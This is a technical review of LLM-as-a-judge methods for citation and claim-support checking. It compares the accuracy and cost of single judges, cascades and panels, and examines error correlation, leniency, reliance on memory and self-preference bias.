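Rao and Callison-Burch replaced their three cheap judges with more expensive models from the same companies. GPT-5.6 Terra cost eight times as much as Luna, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost three times as much as Gemini 3.8 Flash. The cheap judges were significantly more accurate than the decision model Jev in 4 of 27 comparisons and significantly less accurate in 4. The more expensive judges were also significantly more accurate in 4 and significantly less accurate in 2, so the extra spending improved the results very little. However, Gemini 3.1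 Pro is older than the model it replaced, so this is partly a comparison of model generations.

A bigger model can't make up for a missing page. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, on whether references were genuine, without giving them a source or a search tool. All four labelled nearly every reference fake, with high stated confidence, and scored about as well as guessing.

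### Paying for more reasoning

An auditor can also keep the same model and pay for more reasoning. When Do Rosario and Atef raised GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from low to high, the cost of 1,000 verdicts rose from $8.93 to $10.70, but balanced accuracy rose only from 73.8% to 74.1%. The model wrongly accepted 28 of 198 unsupported claims at low effort and 26 at high effort.

This seems to conflict with Verma's finding that GPT-5.4 accepted far fewer wrong pages when it reasoned. The results probably differ because Astra hardly reasoned. Even at high effort, it used a median of 21 reasoning tokens, and the prompt told it not to include reasoning in its output. The experiment shows that the effort setting did little under that prompt, but it doesn't show that reasoning is useless for this task.

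### When a dearer judge is worth the money

Most of these studies are too small to detect the gains they test for. If two judges disagree on 15% of claims, a study needs about 1,300 labelled claims to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference in accuracy. Pavlíček and colleagues calculate that, with 300 claims, they could detect only differences of at least seven to eight points between most of their judges.

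Errors in the gold labels also make judges look closer in accuracy than they are. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), two graduate students labeled 200 facts from biographies and agreed on 73%. GPT-5-nano, a very small model, agreed with one student on 76.5% and the other on 77%, which suggests that it was at least as reliable as either of them. But if the students' mistakes were independent, each was right about 84% of the time, and a five-point difference in accuracy between two judges would have appeared as about three and a half points.

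Suppose a frontier model lowers both error rates by three percentage points, in line with the estimate for Opus and GPT-OSS-120B. On 1,000 claims with average pages, it would correct about 30 verdicts and cost about $22.50 more than a small model, or 75 cents per corrected verdict. An auditor might find that reasonable, since Liu and colleagues paid people a dollar to check a single answer. With large documentation pages and no caching, the cost would rise to about $6.70 per corrected verdict.

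None of these comparisons tests Fable 5.2 against Haiku 5.5, or GPT-6.2 Astra against GPT-6 Luna, so the gain from today's frontier models could be larger or smaller than three points. An auditor can get a rough estimate of the gain by running both models on a few hundred of their own claims and having people label only the claims where the verdicts differ, which takes far less work than labelling the whole sample.

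## Combining cheap and expensive judges

An auditor can use more than one judge. In a cascade, a cheap judge assesses every claim first, and a more expensive one reassesses those where the first judge's confidence is low. In a panel, several judges assess every claim and a rule combines their verdicts. A second judge can improve accuracy only if it is right about some of the claims that the first gets wrong.

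### How a cascade works

The cheap judge in most of these studies is a decision model, because it returns a probability of support p with each verdict. The program converts p into a confidence, which is the probability of whichever verdict the judge gave:

$$c = \max(p,\; 1 - p)$$

If the cheap judge's confidence, c, reaches a threshold, the program keeps that judge's verdict. Otherwise, it sends the claim and the page to the expensive judge and uses the expensive judge's verdict. Let p be the cheap judge's estimate of the probability that the page supports the claim. With a threshold of 0.8, the cheap judge accepts a claim at p = 0.97 and rejects one at p = 0.05, while a claim at p = 0.62 goes to the expensive judge.

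Every claim incurs the cheap judge's cost, and a share q also incurs the expensive judge's:

$$\text{cost per claim} = \text{cost}_{\text{cheap}} + q \times \text{cost}_{\text{expensive}}$$

A cascade can differ from the expensive judge only on the claims that the cheap judge keeps. Its gain in accuracy over the expensive judge alone is therefore

$$P(\text{kept, only the cheap judge is right}) - P(\text{kept, only the expensive judge is right})$$

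If both judges are wrong on the same claims, the cascade saves money but doesn't improve accuracy. To improve accuracy, the cheap judge must be right on some claims that the expensive one gets wrong, and it must have low confidence when it is wrong.

### How a panel works

The usual rule for a panel is a majority vote. Suppose three judges are each wrong on 20% of claims and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong when at least two of them are:

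$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 10.4\%$$

If the three judges are instead wrong on exactly the same claims, the majority is still wrong on 20%, at three times the cost.

Other rules make a panel stricter or more lenient. Requiring every judge to accept a claim lowers the false acceptance rate and raises the false rejection rate. Requiring only one judge to accept it has the opposite effect.

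### Jev and GPT-6 Astra on the same 495 claims

Do Rosario and Atef tested the decision model Jev and the frontier model GPT-6 Astra on the same 495 claims, 45 from each of the eleven datasets in LLM-AggreFact. The false rejection rates in the table were calculated from their published counts.

| | Jev | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, averaged over datasets | 73.3% | 73.8% |
| False acceptance rate | 23.2% (46 of 198) | 14.1% (28 of 198) |
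| False rejection rate | 18.2% (54 of 297) | 26.6% (79 of 297) |
| Cost per 1,000 claims | $0.048 | $8.93 |

Astra costs 187 times as much as Jev and scores 0.6 points higher. The 95% interval for that difference runs from 5.6 points in Astra's favour to 4.5 in Jev's, so the study can't establish whether one is more accurate or whether they are equally good. The difference in their false acceptance rates is much clearer, at 9.1 points with an interval of 4.6 to 13.6.

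The published counts also show how far the errors overlap:

| | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 206 | 148 | 354 |
| Only Jev right | 37 | 4 | 41 |
| Only Astra right | 12 | 22 | 34 |
| Both wrong | 42 | 24 | 66 |

The claims that only Astra judges correctly are mostly unsupported ones that Jev accepted, while those that only Jev judges correctly are mostly supported ones that Astra rejected. These counts are enough to calculate how the two would perform as a panel. Balanced accuracy in the next table pools all 495 claims instead of averaging over the datasets.

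| Rule | False acceptance | False rejection | Balanced accuracy, pooled | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 23.2% | 18.2% | 79.3% | $0.05 |
| Astra alone | 14.1% | 26.6% | 79.6% | $8.93 |
| Accept if both accept | 12.1% | 30.6% | 78.6% | about $5.30 |
| Accept if either accepts | 25.3% | 14.1% | 80.3% | about $3.80 |

Both rules cost less than Astra alone because Jev's verdict sometimes decides the result without Astra. If both judges must accept, for example, the program runs Astra only on the claims that Jev accepted. But neither rule improves balanced accuracy by even one point over Astra alone. Requiring both to accept barely lowers false acceptance, since Jev rejects only 4 of the 28 unsupported claims that Astra wrongly accepts.

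### Escalating by confidence and at random

Do Rosario and Atef used the stored verdicts to simulate a cascade from Jev to Astra. They chose the confidence threshold on four-fifths of the claims, applied it to the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every claim had a verdict. Over 200 random divisions, the cascade escalated an average of 29.9% of claims to Astra. It was 74.1% accurate and cost $2.92 per 1,000 claims, about a third of Astra's price. Its accuracy could be about four points higher or lower than Astra's. Its false acceptance rate was 19.2%, between Jev's and Astra's.

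To test whether Jev's confidence was responsible for this result, they also escalated claims at random. Sending a random 30.9% of claims to Astra scored 73.4% and cost $2.81, while sending the 30.9% on which Jev was least confident scored 74.0% and cost $2.94. The sample is too small to distinguish these scores from each other or from that of Astra alone.

The random cascade did well because Jev and Astra have nearly the same balanced accuracy, so almost any mixture of their verdicts will score about the same. The cascade saves money by sending fewer claims to Astra. An auditor who cares only about balanced accuracy could save more by using Jev alone, which scored 73.3% at about 1/61 of the cascade's price.

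An auditor might still pay for the cascade to lower Jev's false acceptance rate from 23.2% to 19.2%, but escalating the same share of cases at random would lower it to about 20.5%. Setting a stricter acceptance threshold for Jev would also lower it, at no extra cost. Jev's d′, which measures ability separately from strictness, is 1.64, and Astra's is 1.70. If the assumptions behind d′ hold, Jev could match Astra's false acceptance rate of 14.1% with a false rejection rate of about 29%, compared with Astra's 27%.

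Jev's confidence is of limited use for deciding which claims to escalate because it predicts Jev's errors only moderately well. Jev assigns a higher probability to a randomly chosen supported claim than to a randomly chosen unsupported one 86.8% of the time. Its confidence is higher for a correct verdict than for a wrong one only 72.2% of the time. Jev was also wrong on ten claims that it had reported as certain, so no confidence threshold would have escalated them.

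Confidence is still somewhat useful for choosing which claims to escalate. It beat random selection by 0.7 to 2.5 points at all six escalation shares tested, although the researchers had chosen the thresholds on the same claims they scored. A better signal could be valuable. An ideal cascade that escalated exactly the 100 claims Jev gets wrong would score 82.9% at $1.60 per 1,000 claims, even though Astra would correct only 34 of them.

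The choice of threshold was also unstable. In 1,000 fits, the selected threshold was 0.80 in 669 cases, which escalates 17% of claims, and the highest available value in 253, which escalates 65%. Using all the claims both to choose the threshold and to score the cascade gave 75.8% at $1.62, which overstates the score by 1.7 points and understates the cost by almost half.

The study has limitations besides its size. It used only claims that an earlier run of Jev had answered, so it doesn't measure how often Jev fails to answer. That earlier run scored 0.8 points lower on the same claims, a larger difference than the one between Jev and Astra. RAGTruth contributed only four unsupported claims, and a mistake on one of them would lower the headline score by 1.1 points. Both Do Rosario and Atef work for CustomGPT.ai, whose product includes claim checking, and they acknowledge a commercial interest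 in making it cheap. They released their predictions and code.

### When escalation improves accuracy

A cascade helps more when the expensive judge is clearly better on the difficult cases. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested the same two models, mainly on choosing the better of two replies, with the threshold fixed before the test. On 1,610 pairs, the cascade escalated 31% to GPT-6 Astra and was 0.9 points more accurate than Astra alone, at 41% of the price. In a live run on 510 of those pairs, the cascade's median response time was 0.27 seconds, compared with 2.10 seconds for Astra alone. This difference matters for a chatbot that checks its replies before sending them.

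The share of pairs the cascade escalated depended on how difficult the material was. On one benchmark of hard knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding questions, Jev alone trailed Astra by 12 points. The cascade closed 94% of that gap by escalating 65% of the pairs. On two new sets of questions where Jev trailed by 14 points, the cascade matched Astra but escalated 74% of the pairs and saved only a quarter of the cost.

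Jev fell behind Astra mainly on tasks where it had to work out an answer, such as solving a maths problem. When it checked answers against supplied evidence, which is much closer to judging whether a page supports a claim, it scored within about two points of Astra. A cascade can therefore improve accuracy less on most citations, though claims that require a calculation or a comparison of two pages may be an exception.

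Li, Miao and colleagues also explain how to set a threshold from a small labelled sample. With about 100 labels, picking the threshold that looked best carried a 45% risk of losing more than two points of accuracy. They reduced that risk to about 5% by choosing a threshold whose accuracy was acceptable even at the lower end of its confidence interval.

### A cascade made only of cheap judges

The second judge doesn't have to be expensive. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) passed a decision model's least confident verdicts to another decision model. One of their tests used 2,675 responses from RAGTruth, in which people had marked any content that the supplied text did not support. Each judge decided whether the whole response was supported.

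| Judge | False acceptance | False rejection | Balanced accuracy | Cost per 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decider v1.1 | 31.5% | 3.2% | 82.7% | $0.03 |
| Jev | 20.6% | 14.4% | 82.5% | $0.08 |
| GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose model | 5.9% | 28.8% | 82.7% | $4.10 |
| Decider, then Jev for its least confident verdicts | – | – | 84.2% | $0.05 |

The cascade scored 1.6 points higher than the Decider alone, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 2.8. It also scored 1.6 points higher than GPT-6 Sol and cost 1.3% as much, but the interval for that score difference just includes zero. A majority vote of three decision models scored lower than the Decider alone, because two weaker judges could outvote it even when it was confident.

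This is the most favourable result for a cascade on a task close to citation checking, but changing the Decider's acceptance threshold might have achieved as much. At the default threshold of 0.5, the Decider accepts almost a third of the responses that contain unsupported content and rejects very few good ones. Passing its uncertain cases to the stricter Jev probably corrects some of that leniency. If the assumptions behind d′ hold, the Decider could reach about 88% by itself with a better threshold. That estimate is rough, but it is a reason to compare any cascade with the cheap judge alone at a retuned threshold.

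The researchers also chose the models and their order on the full sample, which favours the cascade. The best arrangement differed for other kinds of error. For responses that contradicted themselves, passing any claims to another decision model lowered balanced accuracy.

### GauntletScore and RAIM

GauntletScore, the commercial checker that Hobbs and Hinson sell, is partly a panel and partly a cascade. It works as follows:

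1. Two decision models, Readers A and B, judge every claim.
2. If both find the claim supported with high confidence, the program accepts it.
3. Otherwise, the program also asks Reader C, a general-purpose frontier model.
4. Evidence against the claim counts only if two readers agree on it.
5. A weighted vote settles any remaining disagreement.

GauntletScore splits claims into parts and stores every reading, so a reviewer can trace which part failed and which models judged it unsupported. It scored 79.5% on all 29,320 test claims in LLM-AggreFact, 1.7 points above Reader A and 2.2 above Reader B.

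On a sample of 2,992 claims, GauntletScore scored 80.0%, and Reader C, the strongest of the three readers, scored 79.6% alone. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.7 to 1.4 points, so the combination has no clear advantage in accuracy over Reader C.

Requiring two readers to agree on a contradiction mostly makes the checker less strict. GauntletScore kept more supported claims than Reader C (82.5% compared with 79.7%) but caught fewer unsupported ones (77.5% compared with 79.5%). That may suit an editor who wants fewer false alarms, but an auditor looking for rare unsupported claims would probably prefer Reader C.

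The arrangement also saves less than a typical cascade. Readers A and B settled only 20% of the claims by themselves, so Reader C had to assess the rest. Their verdicts on that 20% were 98.7% correct, which suggests the program could skip Reader C more often. Hobbs and Hinson tuned it for accuracy rather than cost, and they don't publish what the run cost.

A panel of small models can save much more money. Hobbs and Hinson summarise RAIM, a method by Onofri and Di Pietro (2026) that combines ten open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters each. A logistic regression learns a weight for each model and combines their outputs into one verdict. On eight benchmarks that test whether text is faithful to its source, RAIM's balanced accuracy was about 2.9 points below a frontier judge's, at about 1/64 of the price.

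Jev and the small models from Anthropic and OpenAI offer even larger savings over frontier models than RAIM does, so a panel of ten is worth using only if it is more accurate than one cheap judge. RAIM includes a test that uses the judges' own outputs to predict whether the panel will outperform its best member.

### Why different judges make the same mistakes

Adding judges helps less than expected because their errors overlap. In Do Rosario and Atef's sample, Jev made 100 mistakes and Astra made 107. If the errors were independent, the two would be expected to fail together on

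$$\frac{100 \times 107}{495} \approx 22 \text{ claims}$$

Agreement between the two judges is weaker evidence than it seems, because their errors overlap. They agreed on 420 claims and were both wrong on 66 of them, so they were right on 84%. Judges with the same accuracy but independent errors would have been right on about 93% of the claims they agreed on.

In the RAGTruth test, the Decider and GPT-6 Sol shared roughly three times as many errors as they would have if their errors were independent. The excess was similar for Jev and Astra. The overlap is less obvious here because the Decider and Sol were wrong together on only 4% of responses, and their errors were mostly of opposite kinds, with the Decider accepting too much and Sol rejecting too much. But that 4% is about 107 responses, and independent errors would have produced about 34, counting supported and unsupported responses separately.

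Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of texts with the three traditional labels of textual entailment. The average correlation between two models' errors, $\bar\phi$, was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges:

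$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

Even an unlimited number of judges with an error correlation of 0.391 would provide only 1/0.391 ≈ 2.6 effective votes. The error correlation between Jev and Astra is higher, about 0.54, so together they provide about 1.3 effective votes.

The panel of nine models was right on 72.0% of pairs, and its best member was right on 71.8%. On another dataset, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes barely helped, even when they used the correct answers. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current judges could be more or less correlated.

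Agreement between models is more informative when wrong answers can differ. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had several models solve the same problems separately. On a set of maths problems, they all gave the same wrong answer only 0.4% of the time, because mistakes in maths can lead to many different answers. On multiple-choice questions with up to ten options, they did so 14.3% of the time. When models judge whether a page supports a claim, they have only two options, so two judges that are both wrong always agree.

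Rao and Callison-Burch found the same limit in their broader grading tasks. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, three cheap general-purpose models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. A cascade would keep these verdicts because Jev was confident in them, and sending them to the other models would rarely have corrected them.

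Their cascades therefore saved money but added little accuracy. On seven of nine datasets, a cascade that started with Jev matched the best general-purpose judge for less than half its cost. But it was less accurate than the best single judge on six of the nine, and its largest gain over that judge was 1.5 points. Choosing thresholds using the correct answers and trying other settings for the cheap fallback judges raised the largest gain only to 2.7 points. Neither using more expensive fallback models from the same companies nor pooling several judges' verdicts removed this limit.

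Similar training may explain some of the overlap. The Decider's developers used an OpenAI model to label some of its training examples, so it may have learned that model's mistakes. When Rao and Callison-Burch repeated their test with the Decider, general-purpose models also made 86.5% of its most confident errors, compared with an expected 47.9%. A decision model can therefore make the same mistakes as general-purpose models even though its output format is different.

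Some shared errors may also be mistakes in the gold labels. When two judges correctly reject a claim that an annotator wrongly marked as supported, both judgments count as errors. The sample used by Do Rosario and Atef includes ExpertQA, whose labels may be especially unreliable. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, Jev made 72 confident errors on items with several human raters, and the raters disagreed on 62 of them. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people were divided. The 66 shared failures are therefore an upper limit on the number of claims that Jev and Astra misjudged in the same way.

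An auditor who has people label only the claims on which two judges disagree will also miss the errors the judges share. In the Jev and Astra sample, people would label 75 claims and find Jev right on 41 and Astra on 34, but they would see none of the 66 claims on which both judges differed from the gold label. To estimate how often both judges are wrong, the auditor also needs labels for a random sample of the claims on which they agree.

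## Leniency, strictness and other systematic errors

Different judges make many of the same mistakes, so their errors probably share causes. One possible cause is a general bias towards answering "supported" or "unsupported", but findings differ on its direction.

When GPT-4o and the human assessors disagreed at TREC 2024, GPT-4o gave the higher label more than twice as often as the lower one. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, the judge accepted the claim and the researcher rejected it in 85% of their disagreements over full support. But most of the eight judges that Leung and colleagues tested at PricewaterhouseCoopers were too strict, and the judges rejected between 18.3% and 47.0% of supported claims.

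### One scale for all the studies

The share of claims a judge accepts is a poor measure of leniency because it also depends on the mix of supported and unsupported claims. In the PricewaterhouseCoopers study, GPT-5.4-mini wrongly accepted 14% of the unsupported claims and wrongly rejected 18% of the supported ones. It accepted about 26% of all claims, though 18.4% were supported, only because the set had 509 unsupported claims and 115 supported ones.

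*Judging the Judges* (2024) has a measure that doesn't depend on this mix. It treats a judge as knowing the right verdict with probability P_c and otherwise guessing "correct" with probability P₊, which is its leniency. Applied to support, the model gives

$$\text{false acceptance rate} = (1 - P_c)\,P_+ \qquad \text{false rejection rate} = (1 - P_c)(1 - P_+)$$

$$P_+ = \frac{\text{false acceptance rate}}{\text{false acceptance rate} + \text{false rejection rate}}$$

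A judge that is neither lenient nor strict scores 0.5. In the 2024 study, where models marked answers to questions as correct or incorrect, most scored well above that, and Llama 2 70B reached 0.99.

The next table applies the formula to error rates from several studies of support.

| Judge | Claims | False acceptance | False rejection | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | TREC 2024, any support counts | 60.5% | 6.6% | 0.90 |
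| GPT-4o | TREC 2024, only full support counts | 26.5% | 25.5% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5 mini | RAGTIME news reports, only full support counts | 18.5% | 18.6% | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 mini | Leung and colleagues | 4.9% | 33.0% | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Verma's court opinions, first prompt | 63.5% | 4.1% | 0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Leung and colleagues | 2.9% | 32.2% | 0.08 |
| GPT-6 Astra | LLM-AggreFact sample | 14.1% | 26.6% | 0.35 |

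All eight judges that Leung and colleagues tested score below 0.5, from 0.04 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.43 for GPT-5.4-mini. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* doesn't report enough counts to calculate a score. Its judge made about 21 false acceptances and 4 false rejections on 80 claims. The judge was lenient if the researchers rejected fewer than about 67 of those claims, the number at which its two error rates would be equal.

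### Why the studies disagree

Much of GPT-4o's leniency comes from the rule for partial support. Its score falls from 0.90 to 0.51 when only full support counts, with the same labels from the same assessors. GPT-4o often chose "partial support" where the assessors chose "no support", and under the stricter rule that disagreement doesn't affect the score.

Newer models are not always stricter, and the same model's strictness can vary between studies. In the table, Claude Opus 4.6 is extremely lenient on legal citations and extremely strict on Leung and colleagues' report, while GPT-5 mini is neutral in one study and strict in another. GPT-OSS 120B, one of the two strictest judges in the PricewaterhouseCoopers study, gave systems scores about 13 points above the assessors' at TREC 2025.

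Altered claims are a more promising explanation for the judges' apparent strictness, since Leung and colleagues edited about 60% of their claims and the judges caught most of the edits. Unsupported claims that are easy to catch lower a judge's false acceptance rate and make it look strict. But they can't explain why the judges rejected so many supported claims, and they can't fully explain the low false acceptance rates either. About 250 of the 624 claims were unaltered and only 115 were supported, so at least 135 unaltered claims were unsupported. Opus wrongly accepted 15 claims in total. Even if all 15 were unaltered, its false acceptance rate on unaltered claims would be at most 15/135, or 11%, far below its false rejection rate of 32%. By the same calculation, five of the eight judges were strict on unaltered claims too. The calculation can't show whether the other three were.

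The people who set the gold labels may explain more. Opus was one of the six models that drafted Leung and colleagues' labels, so it could rarely be wrong where all six agreed. Nearly all of its 52 errors on support therefore probably fell on the 115 claims that divided them. If they all did, its F1 of 0.672 on those claims implies

$$\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + 52} = 0.672 \quad\Rightarrow\quad TP \approx 53$$

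Including the 37 supported claims that Opus rejected, the reviewer would have called about 90 of the 115 disputed claims supported. Most of Opus's apparent strictness would then be disagreement with one person about difficult claims. The reviewer may have been lax, or may have found evidence that the models missed. The three most lenient judges, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, all had a higher F1 on the disputed claims than on the full set, which would fit either explanation.

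At TREC, the human assessors may have been too strict instead, since the independent person who relabelled disputed pairs was more lenient than they were. A judge with one fixed standard could therefore look lenient compared with those assessors and strict compared with Leung and colleagues' reviewer.

Label quality also complicates the result for GPT-6 Astra. Do Rosario and Atef report that it called 49.7% of their claims supported, compared with 60.0% in the gold labels. In most of those claims, any mistakes were ones that models had made on their own, so a judge can look strict even when no errors have been planted. But Astra did worst on ExpertQA, with a balanced accuracy of 46.1%, which is worse than guessing, and that dataset's labels may be unreliable.

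Prompt wording affects how strict a judge is. In Verma's study, a stricter prompt raised false rejections for every model configuration while lowering false acceptances. Studies give their judges very different instructions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues told their judge to give a claim less credit when undecided, and it was stricter than the annotators in every disagreement. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) uses a prompt with instructions to "be generous" and to count partial support and paraphrases. No one has tested these two prompts on the same claims, so the size of the difference in their effects is unknown.

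Leniency also varies by model, even when the prompt and the annotator stay the same. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Grok 4.1 Fast accepted 14 claims that annotator 1 rejected and rejected 6 that the annotator accepted. GPT-5.2 tended to be stricter than the annotator.

A small trained checker and a prompted judge can differ even more. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search, ran both on 2,000 claims:

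| | LLM judge: unsupported | LLM judge: supported |
|---|---|---|
| **MiniCheck: unsupported** | 8.7% | 20.1% |
| **MiniCheck: supported** | 2.3% | 68.9% |

MiniCheck rejected 28.8% of the claims and the prompted judge rejected 11.0%. In almost all the disagreements, MiniCheck rejected a claim that the prompted judge accepted. This would happen if the two ranked claims similarly but used different thresholds. The audit has no human labels for these claims, so it can't show which threshold is better. Both checkers found the highest rate of unsupported claims in finance (37.5% for MiniCheck and 13.5% for the prompted judge), which suggests that comparisons between subjects are more reliable than the absolute rates.

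The data are therefore enough to separate the effects of the partial-support rule, the model and, in Verma's case, the prompt, but not to determine how much of the gap between TREC and the PricewaterhouseCoopers study comes from the material rather than the annotators. That would require running one judge with one prompt on both sets of claims and having the same people label both.

An auditor can adjust a particular judge without settling the general question. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) gave its judge a few examples of unsupported content that people had marked, which brought its verdicts notably closer to human ones than those of existing automatic methods. Such examples show the judge where the annotators draw the line, so it also picks up any leniency or strictness in their labels.

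### What the judge already knows

A judge's memory of its training data can push a verdict either way:

| | The page supports the claim | The page does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **The judge believes the claim** | Memory and page agree | Memory may cause a false acceptance |
| **The judge disbelieves the claim** | Memory may cause a false rejection | Memory and page agree |

Tests with planted errors mostly don't reveal whether a judge is relying on memory instead of the page. A claim with an altered date is usually both false and unsupported, so a judge could reject it from memory. More informative tests use true claims that the page doesn't state and false claims that it does, such as the invented hot-dog championship.

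*Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) paired statements with random texts that could not imply them. The models of the time were more likely to answer that a statement followed from the text if they remembered the statement as true. This task is almost the same as judging whether a web page supports a claim, but the models tested are several generations old.

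*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's verdict depends on the text it is given. The model gives a verdict and cites sentences as evidence. The researchers delete those sentences and ask again, for several rounds. A model that relies on the text should switch to "not enough information" once the evidence is gone. In the paper's example, the claim is that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. After the supporting sentence is deleted, Llama 3 8B keeps its verdict and cites an unrelated sentence.

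Their measure of immediate sensitivity compares accuracy before and after the first deletion:

$$\text{immediate sensitivity} = 1 - \frac{a_1}{a_0}$$

Here a₀ is the share of claims with the correct original verdict, and a₁ is the share that still get that verdict after the deletion. If a judge is right on 90 of 100 claims and gives the same answer on 54 of them without the cited sentences, its sensitivity is 1 − 54/90 = 0.4. Higher is better, because a judge should change its verdict when the sentences that justify it are removed.

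Deng and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models rely more on memory than on the evidence. A low score after one round is only a weak sign of this, because a document may support a claim in several places, and a model that cites just one of them is right to keep its verdict. Low scores in later rounds are more convincing, since the supporting passages should eventually run out.

The opposite error, rejecting a page because it contradicts the answer the model would give without evidence, is harder to estimate. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) first asked seven models about each claim several times without evidence, and counted a model as confident if it always gave the same answer. When a model was confidently wrong, accurate evidence corrected it in only 25% to 44% of cases. DeepSeek-v3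 changed its answer 41% of the time when it was confidently wrong and 67% of the time when it was wrong but uncertain.

The researchers also rewrote the evidence to contradict what a model confidently and correctly believed. The models kept their original answers in 30% to 72% of cases. Sun and colleagues count this as a success because their models had to decide whether the claim was true. It would be a failure for a model judging whether a page supports a claim, since the verdict should follow the page even when the page is wrong. A model that checks facts well may therefore judge citations badly. The rates probably overstate this problem, because a model judging citations would normally be told to rely only on the page.

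Two studies found that judges given a reference answer do not always follow it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped the reference for a different answer and found that even strong judges often failed to follow the new one, whatever their size. *Task Matters* (2025) found that when GPT-4o disagreed with human graders, it leaned towards its own knowledge. The paper suggests that the problem may grow with stronger models, but it infers this from other tasks and did not test stronger judges.

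Other evidence suggests a smaller effect. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had models write sentences from data about Czech and Slovak subjects, some of it deliberately false. With Kimi K3 as the judge, which agreed well with human annotators, the false data lowered faithfulness scores by only 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 5. A poorer judge would have exaggerated the effect, possibly through the bias discussed here, by marking down sentences that matched the data but contradicted its own knowledge.

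*(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 could reach a conclusion on about half of the claims from memory alone. When the researchers gave the system biased prompts, about half of the retrieved documents changed, but final verdicts shifted by only 0% to 4%. They interpreted this as robustness, but it could also mean that the model made little use of the documents, since a model that answers from memory will give the same verdict whatever documents it is given.

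The simplest remedy is an instruction to ignore outside knowledge, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues include. They didn't test the judge without it, so its effect is unclear. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) enforces a similar rule with a program. The judge rates whether each passage supports or refutes the claim, and the program accepts a verdict of "supported" only if:

- the judge marked at least one passage as supporting the claim, with a confidence of 0.6 or more
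- the judge also reported that the evidence covers what the claim asserts

Otherwise the program changes the verdict to "not enough information". This rule would catch a judge that cannot cite a passage, but not one that marks an irrelevant passage as support, as Llama did for Queen. The rule will also turn some correct acceptances into false rejections.

Training can address the cause more directly. Deng and colleagues train a model on each claim twice, first with the full text and then with the supporting sentences removed, when the correct answer becomes "not enough information". Existing datasets often mark only some of the supporting sentences, so the researchers also remove any that at least two of three other models identify. Models trained this way relied more on the evidence than models trained the ordinary way. MiniCheck's paired articles about the stadium apply the same idea.

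An auditor can use the deletion test without training a model. The auditor takes a sample of accepted claims, deletes the passages that the judge quoted, and runs the judge again. If a claim still passes, either the page has other evidence for it or the judge isn't relying on the page's evidence. A person can then check which explanation is correct.

### Claims by the same model or family

Many of the best-known biases come from studies of a different task, rating the quality of responses. Leung and colleagues point out that Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that models doing this task preferred answers in a certain position, long answers and their own answers. A model judging whether a page supports a claim has no second answer to compare, so the position effect has no direct equivalent unless an auditor sends several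 claims at once. The preference for length may not carry over either, because a longer claim contains more facts that the page might not support. The preference for the judge's own text could carry over, because the claim was often written by a related model.

The closest measurement comes from *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), which had several models judge whether long answers were faithful to a supplied document. Models rated their own answers 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. Some of that gap could be deserved if the judges also wrote better answers. A fair test has to remove differences in both quality and strictness. If S_ij is the support rate that judge i gives to system j, and judges A and B come from the same families as systems A and B, then

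$$(S_{AA} - S_{BA}) - (S_{AB} - S_{BB})$$

is the sum of the two judges' preferences for their own families. Suppose judge A accepts 92% of system A's claims and 85% of system B's, while judge B accepts 84% and 81%. Judge A is more lenient and system A is better, but neither fact accounts for the remaining 8 − 4 = 4 points.

*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* provides a partial check for family preference on real citations, because it used Gemini 3 Flash to judge claims by Gemini 2.5 Pro. On general-knowledge questions, Gemini rejected almost as many claims as Grok, which is from another company. GPT-5.2 rejected more, mostly because it was stricter in using the "overstated" label. A large family preference should have made Gemini clearly more lenient than Grok, but Grok's own leniency could hide a small one.

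*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reviews research on other tasks and shows that findings are mixed on whether models favour their own text. Yang and colleagues tested 20 judges on pairs of equally good answers and found that eight favoured their own text and nine disfavoured it. Chen and colleagues found that models preferred their own passages when the prompt concerned style but not when it concerned facts. The second result is more relevant to judging support, and it suggests that self-preference may be less of a problem there.

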